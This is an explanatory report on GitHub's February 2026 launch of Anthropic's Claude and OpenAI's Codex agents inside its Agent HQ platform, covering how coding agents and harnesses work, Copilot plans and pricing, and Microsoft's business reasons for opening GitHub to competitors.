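# Claude and Codex in GitHub's Agent HQ: the February 2026 launch, its reasons and its results

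## GitHub, Copilot and coding agents before Agent HQ

On 4 February 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where software teams store and review their code, began letting some paying customers assign programming tasks to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub (2026) announced that a customer could assign the same bug report to Claude, Codex, GitHub's own Copilot or all three, and each would propose a change to the code. Claude and Codex were in public preview, which meant customers could use them before GitHub considered them finished. They ran inside Agent HQ, a set of tools for assigning tasks to such programs and following their progress, which GitHub had announced in October 2025.

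### One bug fix, from report to merge

These programs work within a routine much older than they are. For example, suppose a user finds that a team's calendar app doesn't accept 29 February.

The team keeps its code in a repository, which Copes's *A developer's introduction to GitHub* describes as a project's files and their Git history. Git is the program that records each saved change, or commit, so the team can see who changed which line and return to an earlier version if necessary. The user opens an issue, a page in the repository for describing and discussing a bug or request.

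A developer picks up the issue and creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version of the code, called the default branch in GitHub's guide to the workflow, unchanged. The developer finds the faulty leap-year rule, corrects it, adds a test with the date 29 February 2028, and commits both changes to the new branch.

The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the default one. GitHub shows the old and new lines, and colleagues can comment on them. To get comments early, the developer can open the pull request as a draft, which marks it as not yet ready to merge. In this repository, opening a pull request also triggers GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs on temporary machines. A fresh machine copies the branch, runs the team's tests and reports whether they passed. GitHub counted more than 40 million Actions jobs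 every weekday in May 2025.

Suppose the tests pass, but a colleague points out that the new rule wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The developer commits a second correction to the same branch, the tests run again, the colleague approves, and the developer merges and deletes the branch. Microsoft's *Components of the GitHub flow* gives the same order of steps and notes that some repositories require an approving review before merging.

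A program can do the developer's part of this sequence, from taking on the issue to opening a pull request, while a colleague still reviews the work as before. GitHub designed its own agent to work this way, and Claude and Codex later filled the same role.

### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model only produces text, so it needs surrounding software, which programmers call a harness, to open the calendar app's files or run its tests. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes this software, using the version in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, as its example.

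In the calendar case, the harness would first assemble a prompt from standing instructions, the developer's request, an outline of the project, and a list of tools the model may call, such as one for reading a file and one for running a command. The model returns a request, in a fixed format, to read the file with the date rules. The harness checks the request, reads the file and sends its contents to the model along with the earlier conversation. The model then returns an edit, and the harness writes it to the file. The model next returns a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them and sends back the output, including any failures. This loop continues until a reply contains no tool request, the user cancels, or the harness reaches its limit on tool calls. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, the harness compresses the earlier rounds into a summary.

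A coding agent is a model in a harness, working through a task over many steps with little supervision. Everyday usage is looser. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* counts both Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as harnesses, although OpenAI calls Codex an agent. "Claude" is the name of both Anthropic's models and the agent that GitHub offers.

A Copilot customer can therefore choose Claude in two ways. They can pick a Claude model from Copilot's menu, in which case Claude generates the replies but GitHub's harness still writes the prompt, supplies the tools and runs the loop. They can also start the Claude agent, which uses Anthropic's harness as well as its model. GitHub's *Anthropic Claude* identifies that harness as the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. According to VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses*, selecting a Claude model in the Copilot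 harness does not switch the session to the Claude harness. A Copilot subscription can pay for either option, so the bill does not show which one a customer is using.

The choice of harness changes the tools, the commands and the permission settings. A VS Code tutorial on outside agents lists commands that come with a Claude session, including one that runs a security review of pending changes and one that opens CLAUDE.md, a file of project notes that Claude uses across sessions. Inside Copilot's harness, the same models work with instructions that Microsoft's engineers have tuned for them. Kasper reports that Claude models edit files there through one tool and OpenAI's GPT models through another, and that even Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 4.5 get different prompts. VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* unsurprisingly recommends Microsoft's own Copilot harness for day-to-day work, and the others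 for customers who need their particular tools or workflows.

Kasper compares the model to an engine and the harness to the car around it. Outside tests suggest that the harness matters less than this comparison implies, at least for whether a task gets solved. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three harnesses, including Claude Code, on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects with tests that determine whether a fix works. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary on their own. No harness led consistently, and switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one.

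The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come closest to the choice a Copilot customer faces. The model solved 95.1% of 391 tasks in Claude Code, and 93.1% and 93.4% in the two harnesses from other makers, a lead of about two points for Anthropic's own harness. That lead disappeared on the 45 hardest tasks, where the model solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 37 and 38 in the others. The gaps were much larger for a few pairings of model and harness. The open-source harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Chinese model, and with another it beat a simpler harness by 14 points on the hard tasks.

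*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

Harnesses can differ greatly in cost. Providers measure a model's input and output in tokens, fragments of text that are often shorter than a word. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, though some of that gap may come from the way each harness counts. Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices and found a smaller spread, from under 10% to a factor of three or four, depending on the model. None of these studies included Copilot's harness or OpenAI's Codex, so their results cannot be used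 to rank the agents on GitHub. But they make it doubtful that a customer who switches from a Claude model in Copilot to the Claude agent will see many more bugs fixed.

### From code completion to a coding agent

Copilot did much less than an agent when GitHub released it as a technical preview in June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). It suggested the rest of a line or a whole function as a developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored the suggestion. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) compared it to the completion features already in Microsoft's editors but noted that it went further. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive at the time, wrote that hundreds of developers inside the company were using it every day.

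Copilot's suggestions originally came from Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. A chat window followed in 2023, using first GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. In October 2024, GitHub's *Bringing developer choice to Copilot*, by Friedman's successor, Thomas Dohmke, announced the addition of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Every earlier model listed in the post was OpenAI's. Individual developers could now choose which model to use, but GitHub still supplied the harness.

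Two kinds of agent followed in 2025. GitHub introduced agent mode in February and moved it into the regular release of VS Code in April (GitHub, 2025). Agent mode edits and tests code in a loop inside the editor, normally on the developer's own computer. In the February announcement, GitHub also previewed an agent that would work alone, code-named Project Padawan.

GitHub (2025) opened a public preview of that second agent, the Copilot coding agent, on 19 May 2025 and later renamed it the Copilot cloud agent. A developer on the calendar team could assign the 29 February issue to Copilot as they would to a colleague. Copilot marks the issue with an eyes emoji and starts a temporary machine through GitHub Actions. There it copies the repository and searches the code. As it works, it pushes commits to a draft pull request and keeps a log that the developer can read. It asks for a review when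 it finishes, and resumes work when someone comments on the pull request. The person who assigned the task cannot approve the result, so on a team that requires reviews, another person must still approve it.

GitHub at first recommended the new agent for tasks of low to medium complexity in codebases that already had good tests. It offered the agent only on its two most expensive plans, Pro+ and Enterprise, then extended it to the cheaper Pro plan in late June (GitHub, 2025). It would roll out Claude and Codex in much the same way eight months later. By then developers could also use rivals such as the code editor Cursor or Anthropic's Claude Code.

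### The two meanings of Codex

The Codex that joined GitHub in 2026 is a different product from the 2021 model that powered the first Copilot. OpenAI retired that model in March 2023 and did not use the name for two years. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) describes how OpenAI revived it, first in April 2025 for Codex CLI, an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal, and then on 16 May for an agent that works in the cloud.

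The old Codex took code or a description and returned code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the new one loads a copy of a repository into an isolated environment, edits files, runs tests and commits the result, usually within 1 to 30 minutes. The user can turn the result into a pull request on GitHub. OpenAI released it three days before GitHub released its own coding agent, which did very similar work.

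The new Codex agent ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 model adapted for software engineering. Later models have also carried the Codex name. In mid-2026, GitHub listed GPT-5.3-Codex among the models that customers could select within the Codex agent. GitHub's February 2026 launch post, *Pick your agent*, uses "Codex" for both a model and the agent. In it, Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI recalls that the first Codex model, from 2021, helped power Copilot, and then welcomes Codex, meaning the agent, to GitHub.

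### Copilot plans at the time of the launch

Access to Claude and Codex depended on a customer's Copilot plan. Pro+ and Enterprise customers got them first, and GitHub (2026) added Pro and Business three weeks later. Microsoft's *Compare GitHub Copilot plans* lists five plans and their monthly allowances. GitHub publishes prices for all but Enterprise, for which it says only that pricing varies. The Enterprise price below comes from UserJot's *GitHub Copilot Pricing 2026*, a software vendor's guide that gives prices as of September 2025.

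| Plan | Intended for | Price | Premium requests per month | Claude and Codex available from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Individuals | $0 | 50 | Not included |
| Pro | Individuals | $10 a month or $100 a year | 300 | 26 February 2026 |
| Pro+ | Individuals, heavy use | $39 a month or $390 a year | 1,500 | 4 February 2026 |
| Business | Organisations | $19 per user a month | 300 per user | 26 February 2026 |
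| Enterprise | Companies on GitHub Enterprise Cloud | $39 per user a month | 1,000 per user | 4 February 2026 |

An individual could get both agents on the first day for $39. An Enterprise customer paid $39 per user, plus the fee for GitHub itself, which UserJot puts at $21 a month.

Copilot measured use in premium requests, which GitHub (2025) had introduced when agent mode reached all VS Code users, to ration the models beyond the basic one. GitHub at first planned to count every call the coding agent made to a model, which would have made long tasks more expensive than short ones. By the February launch, an agent session used one premium request, however long it ran. A Pro+ subscriber who spent the full allowance on agents could start 1,500 sessions a month, at about 2.6 cents each, with GitHub Actions minutes counted separately. When GitHub (2026) moved Copilot to billing by tokens that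 June, it kept the monthly prices of Pro and Pro+ but ended the flat charge per session.

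## October 2025: GitHub announces Agent HQ

On 28 October 2025, five months after releasing its own coding agent, GitHub promised to let competitors' agents do the same work on its site. It announced the plan, called Agent HQ, at Universe, its annual conference in San Francisco. In GitHub's *Introducing Agent HQ* (2025), Kyle Daigle, the company's chief operating officer, wrote that coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cognition and xAI would become available on GitHub "over the coming months", as part of a customer's paid Copilot subscription. Cognition makes a coding agent called Devin, and xAI develops the Grok models. The definite commitment covered these five companies, though Daigle once added "and more" to the list. He didn't specify which paid plans would include which agents. The only date he gave was for a limited version of Codex, which some customers could use that week.

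Neowin's *GitHub launches Agent HQ* (2025) reported that developers would be able to assign issues to Codex on GitHub itself "later this year". That became possible on 4 February 2026, when GitHub added Codex and Claude.

Three of the five partners supplied statements for the announcement. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, wrote that Claude would pick up issues, create branches, commit code and respond to pull requests, which is everything the developer does in the 29 February fix. Kathy Korevec of Google Labs wrote that Jules, Google's coding agent, would become a "native assignee" on GitHub, so developers could assign issues to it as they already could to Copilot, with fewer manual steps. Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI wrote more generally of bringing Codex to millions more developers who use GitHub and VS Code.

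### From a choice of models to a choice of agents

Copilot customers had been able to choose between several companies' models for a year, but the models always ran in GitHub's harness. On 23 September 2025, for example, GitHub began adding GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI model tuned for use in agents, to Copilot's menu on the Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise plans (GitHub, 2025). Under Agent HQ, OpenAI would bring its whole agent, including its own harness, while GitHub would continue to handle issues, pull requests, access rules and billing.

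GitHub (2025) immediately opened the Codex agent to Copilot Pro+ subscribers in VS Code Insiders, a test version of the editor that Microsoft updates nightly. According to VS Code's *A Unified Experience for all Coding Agents* (2025), a subscriber installs OpenAI's Codex extension and signs in with GitHub Copilot. Copilot handles the calls to OpenAI's models, within its usual rate limits, so the subscriber needs no OpenAI account.

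This preview was a smaller step than Daigle's post implied. OpenAI already offered a Codex extension for VS Code when he called Codex the first partner agent to go beyond its own products and into the editor. The preview added access to Codex through a Copilot subscription and showed Codex sessions in the same list as Copilot's. Subscribers could not yet assign GitHub issues to Codex.

### What customers could use that week

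GitHub released many other product changes around the conference. Burnison (2025), in *November ‘25 enterprise roundup*, counted 26 entries in the company's changelog. Most of the Agent HQ tools were in preview, as TechTarget's *GitHub Agent HQ opens platform to third-party coding agents* reported, and nearly all worked only with GitHub's own agents.

| Part of the announcement | Status in the week of 28 October 2025 | Intended users |
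|---|---|---|
| Mission control on github.com | Released, for Copilot's tasks only | Users of the Copilot coding agent |
| Combined list of agent sessions in VS Code | Test version of VS Code | Copilot users |
| Plan Mode | Test version of VS Code | Copilot users |
| Codex through Copilot | Test version of VS Code | Copilot Pro+ subscribers |
| Custom agents | Released on github.com and the command line | All Copilot users |
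| Automatic security checks and code review | Released, for the Copilot coding agent | All paid Copilot plans |
| Metrics dashboard | Public preview | Organisations using Copilot |
| Administrators' control plane | Public preview | GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers using Copilot |
| Codex on GitHub itself, and agents from Anthropic, Google, Cognition and xAI | Promised | Paid Copilot subscribers |

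Mission control is the interface for starting and following agents' work. GitHub had already used the phrase in August, in *Agents panel*, for an overlay that let developers hand tasks to Copilot from any page of the site. The October version added a fuller view of each task. GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025) describes a page that shows the session's log next to the changed files, so developers no longer have to switch pages to compare them.

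The developer can also steer Copilot while it works. If the log shows Copilot writing a new leap-year rule for the calendar app when the project already contains a correct one, the developer can type an instruction to use the existing rule. Copilot follows it once its current tool call ends. Previously, the developer would have given this feedback in a comment on the pull request.

Daigle promised the same interface on the web, on phones, in VS Code and on the command line, for a "fleet" of agents. VS Code came closest at first, because its test version listed Copilot and Codex sessions together. The regular edition gained a single view for both companies' agents on 12 November, according to VS Code's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025). A day later, GitHub's *Manage Copilot coding agent tasks in Visual Studio Code* (2025) announced that developers could follow the cloud agent's tasks there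 too. GitHub also connected Copilot to Slack, a workplace chat service, and Linear, an issue tracker, so that teams could assign it work from either.

Daigle listed two further controls under mission control. Branch controls let a team decide when automated checks run on code an agent wrote. The calendar team's tests normally start with each pull request, but the team might prefer to hold them until a person has looked at the agent's code.

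The other control concerns identity. An agent acts on behalf of the person who gave it the task, so a complete record must name both. GitHub promised that teams could see which agent was working on a task and manage its access as they would a developer's. For larger companies, it also changed the audit log, which records who did what. GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* (2025) lists a new field that marks an action as an agent's and others that identify the user the agent acted for. The entry for the 29 February pull request would therefore show both Copilot and the developer who assigned the issue.

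Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, told VentureBeat that outside agents would get the security restrictions already built into Copilot's agent. VentureBeat's *GitHub's Agent HQ aims to solve enterprises' biggest AI coding problem* (2025) reported that the agents would commit only to designated branches and run on GitHub Actions machines behind a firewall. By contrast, users typically give standalone tools access to whole repositories.

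### Plans, custom agents and a first review

Plan Mode is for requests that leave out too much detail. A member of the VS Code team tried it with the prompt "add drag and drop", without specifying the page or the items to be dragged. Copilot recommended software libraries and asked what the feature should cover. The developer chose a library and limited the feature to creating links. When Copilot has enough information, it offers to start work or to open the full plan in the editor for changes. The user can then have Copilot carry out the plan locally or pass it to an agent in the cloud.

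Custom agents let a team save instructions that it would otherwise have to repeat. Daigle's examples were "prefer this logger" and "use table-driven tests for all handlers". GitHub (2025) told users to put custom agents in the .github/agents folder, where each file can set a prompt, tools and connections to outside services. A developer picks one of these agents when starting a task. An AGENTS.md file instead holds standing instructions for a project, and VS Code's *September 2025 (version 1.105)* (2025) shows that the editor supported it before Universe. Daigle confused the two features when he wrote that developers define custom agents in AGENTS.md files. VentureBeat and TechTarget both repeated his description, and TechTarget also called the file format new.

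Custom agents are also easy to confuse with the promised outside agents, because other companies, including the software firm LaunchDarkly, wrote some of the custom ones. But a custom agent is a set of instructions and tools for Copilot, and it doesn't bring another company's harness to GitHub.

The first-pass review happens before a person sees the code. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), its analysis program CodeQL searches Copilot's new code for security flaws. GitHub also checks newly added packages against its database of known vulnerabilities and scans for exposed passwords and keys, while Copilot reviews the code for quality. If these checks find a problem, Copilot tries to fix it and records what it did in the pull request's summary.

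The security checks would probably miss a rule that wrongly makes 1900 a leap year, because the error is not a vulnerability. The quality review might catch it, but the human reviewer remains responsible for it either way. Claude and Codex joined GitHub without the security checks, which GitHub extended to them only in June 2026 (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

### The metrics dashboard and the control plane

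The metrics dashboard shows managers how many of their developers actively use Copilot, which features and models they choose, and how much code Copilot contributes. Katie Norton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told TechTarget that many companies were sceptical of general claims about productivity and wanted evidence from their own teams. The dashboard provided only some of that evidence. *GitHub Agent HQ Brings Agent Governance, Third-Party Support* (Sanfilippo, 2025) pointed out that it did not show whether the agents were worth their cost, which customers had to work out from other data.

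The control plane puts an administrator's AI settings in one place. It lists the company's agent sessions from the previous 24 hours, which administrators can filter by agent and by status (running, finished or cancelled). Administrators can publish custom agents for the whole company and stop developers from editing the files that define them. They can also limit which outside tools VS Code's test version may connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software. At launch, only the owners of a company's GitHub account could manage these settings. From 3 November, owners could share the job with other staff, according to GitHub's *Delegate AI controls management to members of your enterprise* (2025).

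### How the press and analysts read the announcement

The next day, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described the plan to investors as though it were already in place. He called Agent HQ "the organizing layer for all coding agents" and said that GitHub "now provides a single mission control" for agents from all five partners, according to Microsoft's transcript (2025). At the time, mission control on github.com handled only Copilot's tasks, and the one outside agent available through Copilot ran in a test version of the editor.

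Most reports that week were clearer about the timing and focused on GitHub's attempt to become the place where companies manage agents from any supplier. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub tackles vibe coding chaos with a control center* (2025) presented Agent HQ as a remedy for teams struggling to keep track of several agents. It also expected developers to give several agents the same task and compare the results. VentureBeat thought customers would find it easier to switch suppliers, though they might give up some of the polish of specialised tools. Futurum Group's *GitHub Boldly Maps Out The Agentic Development Universe* said GitHub wanted to be a "semi-neutral home" for agents. Sources' *Microsoft's agent platform play* focused more on what Microsoft stood to lose if developers moved elsewhere.

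Scott Gainous, vice president of engineering at the hiring-software company Hireology, had paused his team's use of Copilot after seeing test results for Claude Code, but he told TechTarget that Agent HQ "could very well swing us back". Jason Andersen of Moor Insights & Strategy thought the plan was promising because GitHub had so many users. But he noted that most of the partners were model makers already trying to win over developers, and he wanted business-software companies such as SAP and Salesforce to join.

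Forrester's *GitHub Universe 2025* (2025) was more doubtful about demand. Its analysts spoke to customers at the conference and found that most plans to rely on agents were still aspirations. One customer called working with agents "a trust fall" they were not ready to take. The analysts did not expect many companies to adopt the new tools without practical guidance from GitHub.

Some confusion remained about what Agent HQ was. In mid-November Sanfilippo listed Jules and Devin among the agents it supported, although GitHub had promised them only for the coming months, and he classed Claude and Codex as models. VS Code's November release notes used "Agent HQ" for a view inside the editor. By December, DevClass' *VS Code update brings agent overload* reported that the editor now hid its separate list of agent sessions by default. It concluded from GitHub's post that Agent HQ was a direction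 for the company's products, not a feature.

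## Why Microsoft opened GitHub to competing agents

GitHub presented Agent HQ as a way to spare developers from switching between several tools, which was a real benefit, but Microsoft also had its own reasons. Copilot had lost most of its lead in AI coding within a year, and Satya Nadella wanted GitHub to remain the place where companies assign, review and pay for agents' work, whichever model they preferred. Microsoft also did business worth billions of dollars with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could still benefit when a customer preferred their agents to Copilot.

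### CoreAI and the plan to overhaul GitHub

Microsoft began reorganising its programming tools in January 2025, nine months before it announced Agent HQ, by creating a division called CoreAI – Platform and Tools under Jay Parikh, a former head of engineering at Facebook. Nadella (2025), in *Introducing CoreAI*, told employees that the division would combine Microsoft's developer division, its AI platform team and parts of the chief technology officer's office. It would also develop GitHub Copilot, so that Copilot's developers stayed in close touch with the people building the AI platform beneath it. Nadella predicted in the memo that new software would need ways to "orchestrate multiple agents" and a new layer for managing and observing them. He was writing about AI applications in general, but GitHub later promised both for coding with Agent HQ.

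GitHub still had its own chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, who announced in August 2025 that he would leave. CRN's *Microsoft Moves GitHub Into CoreAI Group, CEO Confirms Upcoming Departure* reported that GitHub would become part of CoreAI. GitHub's leaders answered to Parikh's division from then on, according to ITPro's *Microsoft is shaking up GitHub in preparation for a battle*. By October, Parikh led about 10,000 people.

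Late in 2025 Parikh told an internal meeting that Microsoft had to overhaul GitHub to compete with Cursor and Claude Code. Business Insider's *Microsoft reshuffles teams to bolster GitHub*, published in January 2026, quotes a recording of the meeting in which he said, "GitHub is just not the place anymore where developers are storing code." He probably meant that GitHub had to become more than a place to store code, since he then said he wanted it to be "the center of gravity for all of AI-powered software development". The remark could also mean that developers had started to keep their code elsewhere, but Microsoft's own figures showed GitHub growing faster than ever. Business Insider added that Microsoft wanted to turn GitHub into a kind of dashboard for managing several agents.

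In January 2026, a few weeks before Claude and Codex arrived, Microsoft moved a small group of its engineers to GitHub. People familiar with the move told Business Insider that Microsoft wanted to compete better with Copilot's rivals and pursue what Parikh called an "agent factory". Parikh also promised investment in the older parts of GitHub, including Actions, security and the local data storage it needed to enter new countries.

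The Information reported in 2026 that Parikh had gone further in private, telling colleagues that GitHub faced a critical threat. Some of those conversations may have taken place after the February launch, so they are weaker evidence than the 2025 recording of why Microsoft opened GitHub.

### How far Copilot's lead had shrunk

Copilot reached the market more than a year before ChatGPT, and Microsoft used that head start to sell other products. According to a news report quoted by Michael Parekh in the newsletter *AI*, Microsoft won some business from Amazon and Google by bundling Copilot and other GitHub services with its cloud. In 2024, Cursor offered a tool that could handle more complex tasks, while Copilot still mainly completed code as developers typed. If Copilot fell behind, Microsoft would lose a selling point for its cloud services as well as some Copilot subscriptions.

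In mid-2025 Copilot was still the most widely used of the specialised tools. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot Swamps Gemini Code Assist Amazon Q Among Engineers* (2025) reported a survey by Jellyfish, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. About 42% of respondents used Copilot and 28% used Cursor. These figures are not market shares. The percentages for all the tools total well over 100, which means many respondents must have used more than one.

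Revenue estimates showed a steeper decline. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nadella a week after Universe. In the interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Dylan Patel put the combined annual revenue of AI coding agents at $5–6 billion, up from about $500 million a year earlier, when Copilot had almost the whole market. Copilot's revenue had roughly doubled to $1 billion, but its share had fallen from near 100% to under 25%. Nadella did not dispute the figures. He said he loved the chart because Copilot was still on top and the companies chasing it were only a few years old.

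Microsoft's own numbers were more favorable. Microsoft (2026) told investors on 28 January that Copilot had 4.7 million paid subscribers, up 75% in a year, which implies about 2.7 million in January 2025. Nadella gave a much larger figure of 26 million "subs" in the interview with the two Patels, but he was referring to an earnings call in which Microsoft had counted users, most of whom evidently did not pay.

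Developers were less enthusiastic about Copilot than its size suggests. Techzine's *The AI trailblazer GitHub Copilot is running out of road* cites a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which 29% of developers worldwide used Copilot. In the same survey, Copilot's net promoter score (the percentage of users who would warmly recommend it minus the percentage who would not) was 11, far below Claude Code's. The survey included Antigravity, a Google tool released in November 2025, so JetBrains must have conducted it close to the February launch or after it.

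| Date | What the figure measures | Copilot | Competitors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Survey respondents using the tool | 41.9% | Gemini Code Assist 31.9%, Cursor 28.4%, Amazon Q 28.4% | Visual Studio Magazine |
| November 2025 | Estimated annual revenue | About $1 billion | Claude Code and Cursor about $1 billion each, Codex $700–800 million | Patel |
| January 2026 | Paid subscribers | 4.7 million | Not given | Microsoft |
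| November 2025 or later | Net promoter score | 11 | Claude Code 54, Cursor 34, Antigravity 32 | Techzine |

Cursor may also have been attracting more newcomers. Sherwood News' *GitHub may have fumbled one of the biggest first mover advantages* used Similarweb data to show that Cursor's web traffic had overtaken Copilot's. According to the article, this traffic mostly reflects interest from potential customers, because existing ones work inside their editors.

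### GitHub's explanation: less switching and more choice

GitHub's February launch post began with the difficulty of moving between tools. Microsoft's *The OS for Intelligence* (2026), published the same day, called this a "fragmentation tax". Its example is a developer who uses Claude Code for reasoning and ChatGPT for checking logic, and copies text between them and a terminal.

In the calendar app example, the report about 29 February, the colleague's comment about 1900 and the test results are all on GitHub already, so a developer who gives the task to Claude there doesn't have to paste them into another window. The new code comes back as a draft pull request in the same repository. Daigle told Sources that developers shouldn't have to build up "memory and context" separately in every tool. He wanted GitHub to supply that context even to tools that run elsewhere.

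There was also evidence of demand, since 48% of companies in the Jellyfish survey already used two or more AI coding tools. A company that had approved Copilot could now try Claude and Codex, and GitHub's *Claude and Codex now available for Copilot Business Pro users* (2026) states that "No additional subscriptions are required." GitHub had been adding other companies' models to Copilot since 2024, so its talk of choice predated the launch.

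Convenience explains why customers would want the agents on GitHub, but not why Microsoft tied them to Copilot. GitHub could have reduced switching by improving existing connections, such as the one that let Codex users turn results into pull requests, and left customers to pay OpenAI and Anthropic directly. Instead it required a Copilot subscription to use the new agents. This was simpler and cheaper for a team that used only Copilot, but a developer who already paid Anthropic for Claude and had no Copilot plan would have needed a second subscription.

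### The fear of losing developers

Microsoft had good reason to worry that developers would do most of their work in other companies' tools. A developer might plan, write and test a change with an agent in Cursor, and use GitHub only to store the result. Because each copy of a Git repository normally includes the project's history, a team that worked this way could move its code to another host fairly easily. Sources had pointed out this danger at the time of Universe.

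GitHub's executives spoke with the same urgency. "We need to move faster," Parikh told Sources that week. Jared Palmer, a senior vice president who had joined Microsoft ten days before his interview, wanted GitHub to remain "the home where development happens", whichever AI tools developers chose. The risk was real, as engineers at Hireology had already paused their use of Copilot.

Cursor and Claude Code were taking business from Copilot, but developers were not yet leaving GitHub. The competing tools were bringing more work to it. Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel that code written with competing agents ended up in GitHub repositories, and that new repositories and pull requests were at a record high. Microsoft had reported a week earlier that developers merged more than 500 million pull requests on GitHub in the previous year, and credited coding agents with the record use.

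The February launch makes more sense as a defence of the Copilot subscription than of Copilot's own agent. It put two well-regarded alternatives, Claude and Codex, next to that agent at the same price per session. A customer who preferred Claude could now use it and keep paying GitHub.

### Nadella's argument for an organising layer

Nadella gave investors a more ambitious reason on Microsoft's earnings call the day after Agent HQ was announced. Keith Weiss, a Morgan Stanley analyst, asked whether advances in AI could weaken Microsoft's strong position. Nadella replied that even rapidly improving models would have "jagged" intelligence, meaning that a model might be excellent at one task and much worse at another. According to Microsoft's transcript, he said that systems such as Agent HQ could smooth out those differences, and that customers would need such systems even when a model seemed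 "magical".

In his example from office work, one tool creates a spreadsheet, a second revises it without breaking the formulas, and a third analyses the result. For the calendar app, a team might have one agent correct the leap-year rule and another look for dates that the correction gets wrong. If Claude is better at the first job and Codex at the second, the team benefits from having both. The company that runs the shared system also remains useful even as the ranking of the models changes.

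Nadella's argument is plausible, but in February 2026 Agent HQ left most of this smoothing to people. Developers had to choose an agent, read the results and spot the mistakes. Liu and Han and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* both found small differences between harnesses, which also gives some reason for caution. Neither study tested a system that combines several agents, so they do not refute his argument.

Nadella's commercial case was clearer. He described Agent HQ to Dwarkesh Patel as "the cable TV of all these AI agents", with Codex, Claude, Cognition's agent and Grok in one subscription. Like a cable company, GitHub would pay its suppliers but keep the customer relationship and set the prices. It would also keep the record of each agent's work.

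GitHub would grow whichever agent won, but Dylan Patel told Nadella that its market was growing only 10–20% a year, while revenue from coding agents had grown tenfold. Storing the code that other companies' agents produced would therefore give Microsoft only a small part of the new spending. Selling access to those agents could give it more. Nadella said that Microsoft would have several chances to succeed, and that some competitors could "succeed along with us". He compared the situation to cloud computing, where Microsoft has a smaller share than it once had in servers, but a much bigger business.

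Dwarkesh Patel doubted that the organising layer would keep its value. He argued that if models could soon work alone for days, their makers might charge thousands of dollars for what was effectively a colleague, and the software around them would matter less. Dylan Patel added that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from well below 40% to more than 60% in 2025, despite growing competition.

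Nadella answered that competition would still limit what a model company could charge, because a company building on top of models could replace an expensive one. Copilot already had an "auto" setting that chose a model for the user, and GitHub later extended this automatic selection with Copilot Fusion. Nadella also argued that whoever controlled the software around the models would collect data to train their own models, but he admitted that the argument "can be made both ways".

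### What Anthropic and OpenAI gained and risked

Anthropic and OpenAI gained access to customers who already used GitHub and paid for Copilot. Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform, wrote in GitHub's launch post about meeting developers "where they are". The deal was probably most valuable at large companies, where a new supplier often has to pass security and purchasing reviews that Copilot had already passed.

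In return, both companies accepted GitHub as an intermediary between them and these customers. A developer dissatisfied with Claude could assign the next issue to Codex without cancelling anything. Some developers might also decide that Claude on a $10 Copilot plan was good enough and drop their Anthropic subscriptions. Nadella's remark about replacing expensive suppliers shows how Microsoft might use its position in a dispute over price.

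Still, the suppliers had some power. Newcomer's *Microsoft fumbled its lead in AI* described Cursor's dependence on Anthropic's models as a serious weakness, because Anthropic also competed with Cursor for developers. GitHub was less exposed because it had models from several companies and Microsoft had long-term rights to OpenAI's technology. But an Agent HQ without Claude would have been much less attractive to customers like Hireology, and Anthropic could keep selling Claude Code directly whatever happened on GitHub.

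### Microsoft's money in both companies

These suppliers, especially OpenAI, are more than rivals to Microsoft. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and Copilot's early success helped persuade Nadella to commit far more. "GitHub is where that billion to ten billion happened," he said in remarks quoted by Sources.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, the day GitHub announced Agent HQ. Microsoft told investors that its investment in OpenAI had grown roughly tenfold in value and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, or until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person. It could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, an independent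 panel of experts would have to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025, CRN Asia reported. By the end of December, OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or roughly $280 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion in contracted future sales. Microsoft therefore had a strong interest in OpenAI's growth, even when OpenAI's products competed with Copilot.

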